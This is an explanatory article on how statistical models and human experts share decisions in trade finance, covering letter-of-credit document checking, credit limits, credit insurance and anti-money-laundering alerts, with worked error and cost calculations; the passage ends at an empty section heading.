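# Combining AI with expert judgement in trade finance and risk management

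## How models and people share trade finance decisions

Trade finance consists of the payment, credit and insurance arrangements that allow a company to sell goods to a buyer it does not fully trust to pay. Weeks or months can pass between shipment and payment, and the seller, a bank or an insurer has to carry the risk in the meantime. All three make many fairly small decisions about whom to pay, whom to lend to and which transactions to stop, and they now use statistical models for part of the work.

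People mostly remain involved in trade finance decisions that use models. In this hybrid decision process, a model and a person both affect the outcome of a case, under fixed rules about who does what. A human reviewer can catch the model's mistakes but can also overturn its correct answers, and it is not obvious in advance which will happen more often.

### The decisions

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents specified documents, such as an invoice and a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods). The bank's examiners check only the documents, not the cargo. They look for discrepancies, which are points where the documents fail to meet the letter's terms or the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) rules that govern it, and the bank pays or refuses accordingly. A July 2026 opinion article in the ICC Digital Library describes experienced examiners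 as able to tell a technical lapse from a problem that affects the transaction. Its author expects AI to support document review without replacing that judgement, and worries that such examiners are retiring faster than banks replace them.

A supplier grants trade credit when it delivers goods now and lets the buyer pay later. This makes the supplier a lender, although lending is not its business. It therefore needs a credit limit for each buyer, which is the most the buyer may owe at one time. The supplier risks unpaid invoices if the limit is too high and may lose the buyer to a competitor if it is too low.

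Trade credit insurance moves the risk of non-payment from the supplier to an insurer. The insurer's underwriter judges that risk and approves, modifies or declines the limit the supplier wants covered. *What is underwriting in credit insurance?* (2025), a guide from the insurer Atradius, lists the evidence underwriters use: financial statements, payment history, bankruptcy and court records, the state of the buyer's industry and country, sudden jumps in orders, and how openly the buyer communicates.

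Finally, banks have to clear transactions for sanctions, money laundering and fraud. A screening system raises an alert on a transaction, name or application, and an analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper on money laundering and terrorist financing, attributes the large number of alerts to the fixed rules in traditional systems, such as an alert for every cash deposit above €10,000. Many of these alerts turn out to have a reasonable explanation. If the analyst cannot reasonably exclude a crime, the bank must report to the national financial intelligence unit.

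### Five divisions of labour

In the most familiar arrangement, the model advises and a person decides. According to Allianz Trade's *The perfect pairing* (2023), the credit insurer's model of non-payment risk contributes to each buyer's grade, and its staff use this information in their decisions. Because a person remains responsible for every case, this arrangement is expensive when there are millions of cases.

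A person can instead adjust the model's score. Credit2B, a credit information platform for suppliers, uses a neural network to predict whether a buyer will pay late, then converts the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line. For a field experiment described in *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) added a slider to the platform that started at the recommended credit line. Suppliers could move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. Each override, a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation, was therefore a numerical change, with a direction and size that researchers could later compare with what the buyer did.

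Insurers with a heavy flow of applications let the model decide routine cases and refer the rest. In Atradius' *AI, automation and the next era of trade credit underwriting* (2026), a company director says its models automatically process more than 70% of 3.4 million credit limit applications a year. That would be about 2.4 million decisions without an underwriter, with at most about a million applications referred to a person. The figure is the company's own and comes without an error rate or a split between approvals and refusals. The split matters because a model that can approve but not refuse could accept a bad buyer without human review but couldn't reject a good one. Allianz Trade describes a model that approves certain small, simple requests and leaves complicated ones to employees.

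The model may also only set the order in which analysts review cases. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking supervisor, describes one such bank in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). The bank's model gives every money-laundering alert an additional risk score, and analysts review the high-risk alerts first. This example covers transaction monitoring in general, but in trade the same ranking might put an exporter whose invoices had suddenly doubled in value ahead of one with a long, steady record. When analysts don't have time to review every case, the order determines which ones nobody examines.

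Finally, people can check a sample of decisions afterwards. The same Hong Kong bank closes low-risk alerts automatically, has staff check some of them, and tracks the percentage that the system closed wrongly. A credit insurer could check automatically approved limits in the same way. Sampling can show how common errors are, but it corrects only those that staff find in the sample. If staff examine 200 of 10,000 closed alerts and find two mistakes, the bank can estimate that it closed about 100 wrongly, but it will have reopened only two.

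Institutions combine these arrangements as they choose, like the Hong Kong bank, provided they meet any legal duties of review. Dutch banks, for instance, use models to generate and sort alerts, but analysts decide whether to file a report.

### Complementarity

A bank may have good reasons to keep people in a process whatever they do for its accuracy: the law may demand it, or customers may want somebody to talk to. Complementarity is a stricter test. It is the result when a person and a model together make better decisions than either makes alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, express it in terms of loss, a number that measures how far a set of decisions falls short of the truth:

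loss of the team < the smaller of (loss of the person alone, loss of the model alone)

The same comparison can be made for future decisions using expected losses. Suppose that a credit analyst working alone misjudges 12% of buyers, a model misjudges 5%, and the analyst with the model's help misjudges 7%. The analyst does much better with the model's help, but the process still falls short of complementarity because the supplier would do better to follow the model alone. The test is also purely relative, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. A poor analyst and a poor model can pass it by performing slightly better together than either does alone, and it does not account for the cost of collaboration.

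Experiments have found that people and AI together outperform both alone less often than one might expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in many fields, and MIT Sloan reports their finding that combinations did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better where people alone outperformed the model. An average over so many kinds of task cannot show what happens at a trade finance desk, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a person to a good model must help.

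### What people know, and how they treat advice

The best argument for a human reviewer is that the person knows something the model does not. Economists distinguish between hard and soft information. People can record hard information, such as payment history, as data and pass it on without loss. Soft information, such as a supplier's impression of a buyer's management, is difficult to record as data. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, treat the two as ends of a continuum. A supplier's score for a buyer's honesty, from one to five, is still soft information if another supplier would mean something different by a three. One person can collect hard information and a stranger can use it to make a decision, but whoever collects soft information usually has to make the decision too.

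Trade credit was one of the earliest cases of what Liberti and Petersen call hardening. American merchants of the early nineteenth century mostly sold to people they knew and gave credit on that basis. Better transport and communications then brought them customers they had never met. Credit agencies began to collect the opinions of local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduce them to two scores, one for the customer's wealth and one for ability and willingness to repay. A distant merchant could act on the scores without knowing the customer or the informant, but the scores left out the context in which the informant had formed the opinion.

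Costello and colleagues note that machines can process soft information if it is public, as social media posts are. People have the advantage with private information, such as a conversation with the buyer's finance director or a rumour at a trade fair. Opaque borrowers and complex cases therefore pose different problems. Little data exists about an opaque borrower, and a supplier's private knowledge may fill a gap in the file. A complex case has many recorded facts to weigh together. The file may already be full, and the reviewer then has to weigh the same facts better than the model does.

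Private knowledge helps only if the reviewer uses it at the right moments. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a model's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, which researchers first documented with older automated systems in settings such as aviation. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, as when an examiner misses a discrepancy because the software did not mark it. They also act on wrong advice, as when an underwriter approves a failing buyer because of a good score.

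It is less certain how far professionals show automation bias in their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in or knowledge of what they were judging, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. The four studies that did not find the bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find it under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. This is mildly good news for banks, but thirteen studies are not many, and an examiner with a long queue may have reason to hurry.

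Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a model's output even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. An underwriter with twenty years in the steel trade may not believe a score that contradicts his own assessment.

### When review reduces errors

Three numbers determine whether review helps. Suppose a reviewer checks the model's answer in every case, and each answer is either right or wrong. Let e be the model's error rate on these cases. Let r be the correction rate, the share of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and let w be the false-override rate, the share of the model's right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

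Per case reviewed, the reviewer removes e × r errors and adds (1 − e) × w new ones. If all errors cost the same, review reduces errors only when

e × r > (1 − e) × w

or, with the terms rearranged, when r / w > (1 − e) / e. The second form shows how demanding the condition becomes as models improve. With a model that errs on 20% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. With a model that errs on 5%, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely. Somebody who overrides at random changes right and wrong answers at the same rate, and so helps only if the model is wrong more than half of the time.

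Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent inequality from the joint probabilities of right and wrong answers. It is one of two conditions for complementarity; the other is that the final decisions must also beat the person working alone. Their framework helps explain why neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion determines the outcome by itself, since the outcome depends on the gap between r and w. Automation bias lowers w as well as r, because a reviewer who accepts every model answer never overturns a correct one. Algorithm aversion tends to raise both.

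Campagner and colleagues also examined seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw a model's, and then made a final decision. Medicine differs greatly from trade finance, but unlike most studies, this one provides the counts needed to calculate r and w. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the model's wrong answers but changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. The model was wrong on 20% of the readings, and the final decisions were wrong on 23%. Endoscopists examining colorectal lesions corrected 42% of the model's errors and changed only 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Their final error rate was about 20%, compared with 27% for the model alone and 23% for the endoscopists alone. Complementarity appeared in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the doctors had been more accurate than the model before they saw its advice. In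 the other four, the model had been more accurate.

The effect of human review depends heavily on which cases reach the reviewer. In a hypothetical example, a model assesses 1,000 buyers and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong assessments they see and overrides 5% of the correct ones.

| | No review | Review all 1,000 cases | Review the 200 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors among reviewed cases | 0 | 50 | 40 |
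| Errors the reviewer puts right | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 0 | 47.5 | 8 |
| Expected errors at the end | 50 | 67.5 | 34 |

If the reviewer checks all 1,000 cases, the number of errors rises. The reviewer corrects 60% of the 50 errors, which is 30, but spoils 5% of the 950 right answers, which is about 48. Now suppose that the model also reports how certain it is, and that the 200 least certain cases contain 40 of the 50 errors. If the reviewer checks only those 200, 16 of their errors remain and 8 new ones are added. With the 10 errors in the unreviewed cases, the total is 34. Review reduces errors only when the model's error rate is above w / (r + w), where r is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and w is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. For this reviewer, that break-even rate is about 7.7%. The model's error rate is 20% in the 200 least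 certain cases and 1.25% in the other 800.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's certainty is related to its accuracy. If it isn't, the 200 cases contain only 10 errors, and reviewing them leaves 53.5 errors in all. The second is that the reviewer is as good on uncertain cases as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful, since what confuses a model may well confuse a person. If the correction rate in those 200 cases fell to 40% and the false-override rate rose to 10%, the reviewer would correct 16 errors and introduce 16 new ones, leaving the total unchanged.

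Errors rarely cost the same, however. Let G be the saving when a reviewer corrects a wrong answer, H the loss when a reviewer spoils a right one, and k the cost of reviewing a case. Review is then worthwhile when

e × r × G − (1 − e) × w × H > k

Suppose the model recommended approval for all 1,000 buyers in the example, each bad buyer costs the supplier $20,000 in unpaid invoices, and each good buyer turned away costs $1,000 in lost profit. Reviewing every case would then save $552,500 before the reviewers' pay, even though it raises the number of errors. If each review costs $150, the net saving is $402,500. Reviewing only the 200 least certain cases saves more, $442,000 net, because the other 800 reviews save $80,500 but cost $120,000. A supplier that compared the average saving of $552.50 per review with the $150 cost would wrongly conclude that it should review every case.

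### Missing outcomes

Estimating r and w requires knowing which answers were right. A lender sees whether an approved borrower repays, but not whether a rejected one would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) illustrates it with lending, bail and hiring. The lender can therefore later score a reviewer's decision to approve a borrower the model refused, but not a decision to refuse one the model approved.

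Judging reviewers only by recorded defaults can make a bad reviewer look good. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 approved buyers would default, and that a reviewer refuses 100 of the 1,000 at random. On average, the supplier's books will show 45 defaults instead of 50, but they won't show the 95 good buyers the reviewer refused. Tests of models have a similar limitation. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, an evaluation on available data measures a model's error only among the people whom earlier decision makers approved.

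Researchers can try to fill the gap by studying approved borrowers who resemble the rejected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that support precise estimates. Among cases with the same recorded data, approval must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of approval. The first assumption fails when a human decision maker uses information that isn't in the records. For example, a supplier might refuse credit to a buyer who was evasive on the telephone. The buyer's records look like those of others who received credit, but the buyer may be a worse risk. Such soft information is the main reason for keeping the supplier in the process, so human judgement is hardest to evaluate in the cases where it can contribute most.

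In trade credit, unlike most lending, a firm can sometimes learn how a buyer it refused would have paid. The buyer may still get credit from other suppliers, and insurers and platforms pool the payment records. These records are imperfect evidence because buyers choose whom to pay first. Atradius observes that important suppliers generally continue to be paid on time for longer than unimportant ones, so a buyer's good record with a major supplier may be a poor guide to how it would have treated a small one. A lender could also approve a few rejected applicants at random and track whether they pay, if it is willing to bear the losses.

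Even after a suspected money laundering case has been reviewed, there is often no reliable way to tell whether laundering took place. Banks train their models on labels such as whether an analyst escalated the alert, or whether the bank filed a report or dropped the client. The Dutch Banking Association concedes that none of these is a gold standard. All three record how the bank responded to its suspicion, and an analyst may be right to overrule the model even if no later event proves it.

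## Checking documents under letters of credit

A bank that refuses documents under a letter of credit can always ask someone else to recheck them, because compliance depends only on the documents, the letter and the rules, which all stay on file. A lender, by contrast, may never learn whether a borrower it refused would have repaid. The mistakes that software and people make in document checking should therefore be fairly easy to count, although few such counts exist.

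### From presentation to payment or refusal

Suppose an Indonesian manufacturer sells suede shoes to a British importer for $100,000, and the importer's bank in London issues a letter of credit (a "credit"). Once the shoes are aboard a ship, the manufacturer gives the London bank an invoice, a bill of lading, a packing list and a draft, which is the formal demand for payment. Bankers call this delivery of documents a presentation.

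The credit adopts UCP 600, ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007). These private rules govern a credit only if its text expressly adopts them. Under article 14, the bank must decide from the documents alone whether they appear "on their face" to comply. The examiner doesn't read the sales contract, and a dispute over it doesn't release the bank from its promise. The bank has at most five banking days after the day of presentation to decide.

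Data in one document must not conflict with data in another or in the credit, but it need not be identical, and the examiner has to read it in context. The rule is stricter for the invoice, whose description of the goods must correspond with the credit. Other documents may describe the goods in general terms. If the credit describes the goods more specifically than "footwear", a bill of lading for "footwear" could comply, but an invoice for "footwear" would not.

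If the documents comply, the bank must pay. If they don't, it may refuse, or it may ask the importer to waive the discrepancies. The bank alone decides whether to ask, it doesn't have to accept the waiver, and asking doesn't extend the five days. According to ICC's *ISBP 821 Revision Draft 2* (2025), a draft of new guidance for examiners, a bank that has accepted discrepant documents before need not accept a similar discrepancy later. Because some past payments followed a waiver, a bank that trained software on them could teach it to treat discrepant documents as compliant.

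A bank that refuses documents must send a single notice by the close of the fifth banking day. Article 16 of UCP 600 requires the bank to state in the notice that it is refusing, list each discrepancy it relies on, and say what it is doing with the documents. A bank that fails to follow the article can no longer claim that the documents don't comply. In one dispute recorded in the ICC Digital Library, the seller's side rejected a refusal on the grounds that the message neither expressly refused payment nor accounted for the documents. *Serving notice under art 16(c)(iii) of UCP 600*, in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law, explains that the English court in *Fortis Bank v Indian Overseas Bank* (2010) held that a bank must also do with the documents what it promised in its notice.

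Under these rules, an examiner has to find every discrepancy as well as reach the correct verdict. If the examiner finds only one discrepancy out of three, the bank has good reason to refuse, but it can't add the other two later if the manufacturer corrects the first. The examiner also has to avoid reporting discrepancies that don't exist, because a bank that refuses complying documents has broken its promise to pay.

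### What software does at each step

Software first sorts the pages into invoices, bills of lading and other document types. It can't rely on titles, because ICC's *International Standard Banking Practice*, the guidance that examiners use alongside the rules, accepts a packing list titled "Packing Note", or with no title, as long as it contains packing details. Banks must disregard a document that the credit doesn't require, but software that mistakes an extra certificate for a required one will check it anyway and may report a false discrepancy.

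The next step is to extract the names, dates, amounts and ports. Standard Chartered's *Augmented intelligence*, an article on AI in the bank's trade business, claims that current tools do this far better than older text-recognition software. It also describes language models that then compare the extracted data with the terms of the credit.

The comparison is difficult because the credit states its requirements in free text. A single clause may ask for a bill of lading made out to the order of a certain bank, with freight prepaid and the importer as the party to notify on arrival. In *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn such a clause into separate checks, such as "the notify party on the bill of lading equals the applicant in the credit". A conventional program then carries out each check using one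 of six operations, which test whether a value is present, is absent, equals another value, contains it, is no greater than it or is no smaller than it.

Choi and colleagues point out that a language model that judges compliance itself can reach different decisions on identical facts. The conventional program always gives the same answer for the same check and the same facts. It also records each check and the evidence behind it, which an examiner can use to draft the refusal notice.

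Some banks let the seller run the check first. The ICC Digital Library reports that South Korea's Hana Bank launched a service in 2025 that reviews exporters' documents and lets them fix discrepancies. If the service flags a discrepancy by mistake, the exporter may make an unnecessary correction, but that does much less harm than a wrongful refusal. The bank's sanctions and money-laundering checks on the same documents are separate.

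### Three discrepancies

Suppose the presentation from Indonesia reaches London on Wednesday 27 May 2026. The carrier issued the bill of lading on 30 April, and a stamp on it shows that the shoes went on board on 4 May. The credit sets no presentation period, so the manufacturer had 21 calendar days after shipment to present the documents. Under UCP 600, the on-board date in the stamp counts as the date of shipment, and the count starts the next day, so the twenty-first day is 25 May. That is a bank holiday in London, so the last day for presentation moves to 26 May, and the documents are one day late.

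Software can get the last day wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. If it extracts the issue date instead of the stamped date, it will put the last day at 21 May. If it has no calendar of London bank holidays, it will arrive at 25 May. Either mistake would have produced a false discrepancy had the documents arrived on 26 May. With the right date and calendar, the calculation leaves nothing for an expert to interpret. The bank has until 3 June to send its notice.

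If the software misreads a $100,000 invoice total as $10,000, it will report a conflict with the $100,000 on the draft. An examiner who opens the scanned invoice can dismiss this finding in seconds. A misreading is much more dangerous when it hides a conflict. If the invoice bills the importer for 10,000 pairs but the packing list shows 1,000, and the software misreads the second figure as 10,000, it will report no conflict and the examiner will have no reason to check the scans.

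Fuzzy matching scores how similar two pieces of text are. It copes well with small differences in formatting, but *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), on work at the German central bank, notes that it also treats $10,000 and $100,000 as nearly the same. A program that checks documents can reasonably use fuzzy matching for company names, but it has to compare amounts exactly. It also shouldn't do too much arithmetic. Banks check only whether stated totals conflict with the credit or with other documents, so a program that multiplies each price by its quantity may report errors that are outside the bank's job.

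A credit may call for "suede shoes" while the invoice describes "suede ankle boots". ICC's guidance settles some cases of this kind by example. "Mashine" for "machine" is harmless because the misspelling doesn't change the meaning, but "model 123" for "model 321" is a conflict. An invoice may add detail to the credit's description unless the detail appears to change the nature, classification or category of the goods, as "Imitation Suede Shoes" would.

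A test for equality would wrongly reject "mashine", and a test for whether the invoice contains the words "suede shoes" would wrongly pass "Imitation Suede Shoes". Neither test can settle whether ankle boots are a kind of shoe or a different category of goods. A language model or an examiner can give an opinion, but the guidance has no example that covers this. The bank can refuse this presentation because of the late date alone, but if the manufacturer had been a day quicker, payment would have depended on whether ankle boots count as shoes.

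### Assigning documents to checkers

Banks that keep people in the process have to decide who checks which documents. Khalil, Hadid and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated Artificial Intelligence and optimization model for operational efficiency*, propose an integer linear programme to do this. This is a standard mathematical method for finding the best plan when some choices must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a document goes to a particular checker and 0 if it doesn't. After AI has indexed the documents by criticality and discrepancies, the model assigns them to human checkers based on this information, the money at stake, and each checker's expertise and availability.

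In a simple programme with these ingredients, the variable xᵢⱼ equals 1 if document i goes to checker j and 0 if it doesn't. Let Rᵢⱼ be the risk that remains if that checker reviews that document. The risk is higher for a critical document or a large sum and lower for an expert checker. Let tᵢ be the time that document i takes and Tⱼ the time that checker j has. The programme then looks for the plan that will

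minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

while giving every document to exactly one checker (Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1) and no checker more work than they have time for (Σᵢ tᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Tⱼ). Khalil and colleagues have a second aim, which is to use as much of the checkers' capacity as possible. A planner can combine two such aims by giving each a weight, and then change the weights to see how much of one aim the other costs.

Khalil and colleagues report that, in case studies, their model reduced operational risk by 68.3% compared with baseline practices. The checkers used 34% of their capacity under plans that put risk first and 73% under plans that put efficiency first. The risk-first plans may have reserved important documents for the most expert checkers, leaving the others with little to do.

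The 68.3% figure is best understood as a reduction in a modelled risk index rather than in observed losses. A programme of this kind can only minimise a quantity that its designers have written as a formula. Data from real banks can make the inputs realistic, but the reduction is still the difference between the formula's values under two plans. To show a fall in losses, a bank would have to use the plan and count its mistakes afterwards.

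Suppose that a $2 million presentation has a 10% chance of containing a discrepancy that the software missed, and a $50,000 presentation has a 2% chance. A senior checker misses 5% of such discrepancies and a junior misses 20%, and each has time for one presentation. If the junior takes the large one, the expected value at risk is $40,050. If the senior takes it, the figure is $10,200, a reduction of 75%. But the bank has assumed those miss rates. If the senior also misses 20%, the expected value at risk is $40,200 whoever takes the large presentation, so giving it to the senior does not reduce the risk.

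The percentage also depends heavily on the baseline. In his doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Modeling for Letter of Credit Process in the Trade Ecosystem* (2025), Khalil describes what appears to be the same model, with the same range of utilisation. There, the modelled risk is 96.6% lower than with AI examination and 97.9% lower than with human examination. If both figures refer to the same plan, human examination carried about 1.6 times as much modelled risk as AI examination. This ratio comes from a formula rather than counted errors, so it may largely reflect the assumptions about checkers.

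The model can still help a bank send the largest and most doubtful presentations to its best examiners. This is a sensible way to assign the work, and a program can do it faster than a manager with a spreadsheet. But the bank can't use the figures to predict how many discrepancies its checkers will catch.

### How accurate the software is

The figures published by suppliers of checking software mostly describe speed or volume. In *How LLMs are transforming trade finance operations*, two Cleareye.ai executives, Somasekhar and Collaku, claim a reduction of up to 40% in processing time. The head of its competitor Traydstream told Jacob Atkins, for *Are robots coming for your job?* (2025), that his platform handles 50–70% of the "mundane" work that people do, and that AI now usually finds many more mistakes in a document than a person does. This may be true, but software that raises more false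 discrepancies would also appear to find more mistakes, so the claim means little without a count of how many were real.

*Artificial Intelligence Role in Automation of Trade Document Examination* (Khalil and Kerbache, 2022), an early study by researchers in Qatar, tested AI against human checking experts and reported significantly fewer errors and shorter processing times with AI. People still had to handle the discrepancies the software raised. The test predates the current generation of language models, and Khalil himself ran trade finance processing at Qatar National Bank.

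The test by Choi and colleagues, who work at the technology arm of a South Korean banking group, is much more informative. It used 345 real cases from one institution. Three in-house annotators with trade finance experience broke the requirements for the bill of lading and the invoice into 4,871 conditions and judged whether the documents met each one. The software's 38 data fields covered 92% of the conditions, and the researchers left the other 378 out of the scoring.

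Their system detected 93% of the covered conditions, so it never checked about 315 of them, or nearly one per presentation. Its verdicts were correct on 82% of whole requirements, some of which combine several conditions. An agent that used the same underlying model but looked up the facts and judged them itself was correct on 54%, and did worse on both satisfied requirements and discrepancies.

Presentations in this test had an average of about eleven requirements. If errors were independent, software that was 82% accurate on each requirement would get all eleven right in only one presentation out of nine. Errors probably cluster in difficult presentations, so the true share may be higher, but a bank that relied on the software alone would still have an incomplete examination in many cases.

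Accuracy on the final verdict was a poor measure of the systems, because a rule that passed every presentation without reading it scored higher than any of them. Such a rule is right about every compliant presentation and wrong about every discrepant one, so a system can score below it only by wrongly refusing more compliant presentations than it correctly refuses discrepant ones. Every system therefore made more false refusals than correct ones when judging whole presentations.

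The results may overstate how well the software performs. Every system worked from facts that people had already checked, so none could misread a figure. The test covered only two kinds of document, and no case contained a carrier's remark about damaged goods. On the other hand, the underlying model had only nine billion parameters, because the institution couldn't send confidential records to an outside service. The researchers also trained it only on artificial examples. Larger models may do considerably better, and some banks can use them. Somasekhar and Collaku, for example, offer clients a commercial model that reads images as well as text.

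Larger models may still struggle with long documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well several recent models found errors in other financial documents, using F1, a score that falls both when a model misses errors and when it reports false ones. Scores dropped from about 40% to 17% as the documents grew from 2,500 words to 50,200. Most presentations are shorter than the longest of these documents, and the errors were not discrepancies under a letter of credit, but a long presentation may well be harder to check than a short one.

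Missed discrepancies matter more to a bank than the average suggests because of how people review the results. A false discrepancy appears on the examiner's screen with its evidence, and the examiner can dismiss it. A requirement that the software never turned into a check doesn't appear, and Choi and colleagues warn that the record shows only what the software checked. *Will artificial intelligence replace the seasoned trade document checker?* (Gupta, 2023), an article for an outsourcing firm, reports that an ICC white paper nonetheless suggested aiming for a high degree of automation in which people handle only exceptions. Under that arrangement, nobody would correct missed discrepancies in the presentations that the software passes. A safer screen would show each clause of the credit beside the checks that came from it, so that examiners could see which clauses had none.

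### Whether interpretation still needs experts

A July 2026 opinion article in the ICC Digital Library expresses doubt that AI can replace examiners' judgement. It gives the example of working out how a particular ICC Opinion (a ruling on a disputed point) applies to a document. This view is based on experience, and the article reports no test of it.

The rules leave room for judgement. ICC's *ISBP 821 Open Items April 2024* records comments on the correct interpretation of the sentence that forbids conflicting data. The later draft explains that examiners must assess together the credit's requirements, the document's structure and purpose, the rules, and standard practice. If practitioners still need help with that sentence seventeen years after it came into use, no list of comparisons is likely to capture its meaning.

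Choi and colleagues ran their checking program on requirements that the annotators had translated by hand, which ruled out mistakes by the language model. The program still disagreed with the annotators' judgement on 182 requirements. Two outside experts reviewed all of them and found no error in the human labels. The errors came from the six operations and from how the program tidied up text before comparing it.

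The test is good evidence against fixed comparisons but weaker evidence for human experts. Some of the gaps don't involve deep interpretation. For instance, the program couldn't test whether a customs code had six digits, but a programmer could quickly add that operation. The test also doesn't show that a language model couldn't interpret the harder cases. The systems that relied on a model's judgement did badly, but they used the same small model.

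The claim that interpretation needs experts is plausible but will remain unproven until someone compares experienced examiners with a strong language model on disputed descriptions such as the ankle boots, with an independent panel deciding who was right. The test would also have to measure how often the examiners disagree among themselves. That rate can't be calculated from the Korean annotators' labels, because they reviewed one another's labels instead of judging each case separately.

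UCP 600 treats whether the documents conflict and whether to waive the conflict as separate questions. Advocates of human judgement sometimes confuse the two. Ben Arber, chief executive of the software supplier Complidata, argues that AI can flag a mismatch but can't determine whether it is material or whether to waive it. Software might become very good at identifying conflicts, but however accurate it is, the rules leave the waiver to the bank and the importer. Their decision depends on whether the importer still wants the goods and whether the bank trusts the importer to pay for them.

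Banks have other reasons to keep people involved. Standard Chartered wants human review because language models can invent facts, and expects to need it until the models mature. *AI driven transformation in trade finance* (2025) calls full automation impractical because of regulation and a lack of trust. Better models might solve the problem of invented facts without removing these other two obstacles.

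### The loss of trained checkers

If banks still need experts, they need a way to train them. People new to trade finance traditionally spent their first few years in operations, checking documents, before moving on to structuring deals or running teams. Atkins reports that this route has largely disappeared in developed markets, just as many experienced staff approach retirement. AI now takes over the routine work that beginners used to learn from.

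The decline began before AI. Some large banks had already moved the work to countries with lower wages, and Arber observes that structured training, particularly programmes that rotated staff between departments, largely disappeared over the past decade. Graduates who do join tend to prefer travelling and meeting clients to examining stamps and container weights. Banks therefore reply that AI will do work they already struggle to recruit for. The head of international banking at First National Bank of Omaha, which has a trade operations team of six, told Atkins that he wants to use AI to handle more trade without hiring many more staff.

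This reply explains why banks buy the software, but not where the next generation of experts will come from. Arber proposes apprenticeships, pairing junior staff with senior mentors, and tools that explain why they flagged something. His company sells such a tool. The ICC article suggests training based on scenarios and simulations, and adds that challenging AI's output may become a skill in its own right.

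Simulations could improve on the old apprenticeship in one respect, because a trainee could see ten rare discrepancies in a morning but might wait years to meet one in real work. Explanations of flagged items are less promising on their own, because they teach beginners about discrepancies the software can already find, and the bank most needs examiners who notice the ones the software misses. Neither Arber nor the ICC author offers evidence that people trained in these ways become as good as those who learned by checking thousands of presentations.

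A bank could preserve some of that practice by giving trainees a share of real presentations with the software's findings hidden. A senior examiner would compare the trainee's list of discrepancies with the software's and settle the differences. This would take time that the software was supposed to save, but it would keep people in the habit of reading documents in full and let the bank estimate how many discrepancies its software misses.

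## Setting credit limits for business buyers

Unlike document examiners, suppliers have no rulebook for deciding how much credit to give a buyer. The best limit depends on whether the buyer will pay and how much more it would buy with more credit. Human judgement is harder to score here than in document checking, but researchers have tested it more rigorously. Costello and colleagues ran a randomised field experiment with Credit2B, the platform whose slider lets suppliers adjust a recommended credit line. They released a detailed draft in October 2019 and published the article in 2020.

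### From payment records to a credit line

Suppliers that join Credit2B must upload a monthly report showing what each customer owes and how overdue each debt is, in 30-day bands. Suppliers that fail to do so lose access to all credit information. Credit2B combines these reports with financial statements, credit bureau data and notices such as bankruptcy filings. In 2018 it recorded nearly 23 million trade transactions.

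A score from 0 to 100 expresses the neural network's estimate of the probability that a buyer will pay on time. Credit2B describes buyers above 80 as almost certain to pay and those at 20 or below as very unlikely to pay. Costello and colleagues cite a 30% improvement in accuracy over large competitors' models, but that figure comes from a paper whose authors include two members of Credit2B's management team.

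Every supplier sees the same score for a given buyer, but the recommended credit line varies with how much the two companies trade. The software first estimates the largest exposure the supplier could tolerate if the buyer had a perfect score, then reduces it for risk:

recommended line = maximum exposure × discount for the score

The exact formula is proprietary. If the software multiplied the maximum exposure by the score as a percentage, a buyer with a maximum exposure of $200,000 and a score of 70 would get a credit line of $140,000. A supplier might therefore accept the risk score but disagree with the recommended line because it expects the buyer to order more than the software predicts.

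The credit limit matters more in trade credit than in most lending because the supplier can vary little else. Trade credit generally carries no interest and no covenants (conditions that banks attach to loans), so a supplier that is unsure about a buyer usually can't charge more, as a bank can, and can only lend less.

### What the slider changed

Many suppliers limited how far their credit departments could depart from Credit2B's recommendation. Some required them to follow it strictly, while others let them depart from it slightly or with a senior manager's approval. Most required Credit2B's credit report to approve a loan. In a survey before the experiment, the 14% of suppliers that responded rated their satisfaction with the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average. One supplier wanted the credit limit to reflect its relationship with the customer and its knowledge of the business.

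The slider ran from "Conservative" to "Aggressive", with the model's recommended credit line in the middle. Moving the slider changed the credit report, so a supplier could choose a different line and still have the report its approval process required.

Suppose the model recommends a $100,000 credit limit for a furniture shop, but the supplier's credit manager has heard that the shop lost its largest customer. The slider gives her no new information, but it makes this soft information easier to use. She can lower the limit to $60,000 and print a report that shows that figure, whereas without the slider she might need her superior's permission to set a lower limit.

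### The experiment

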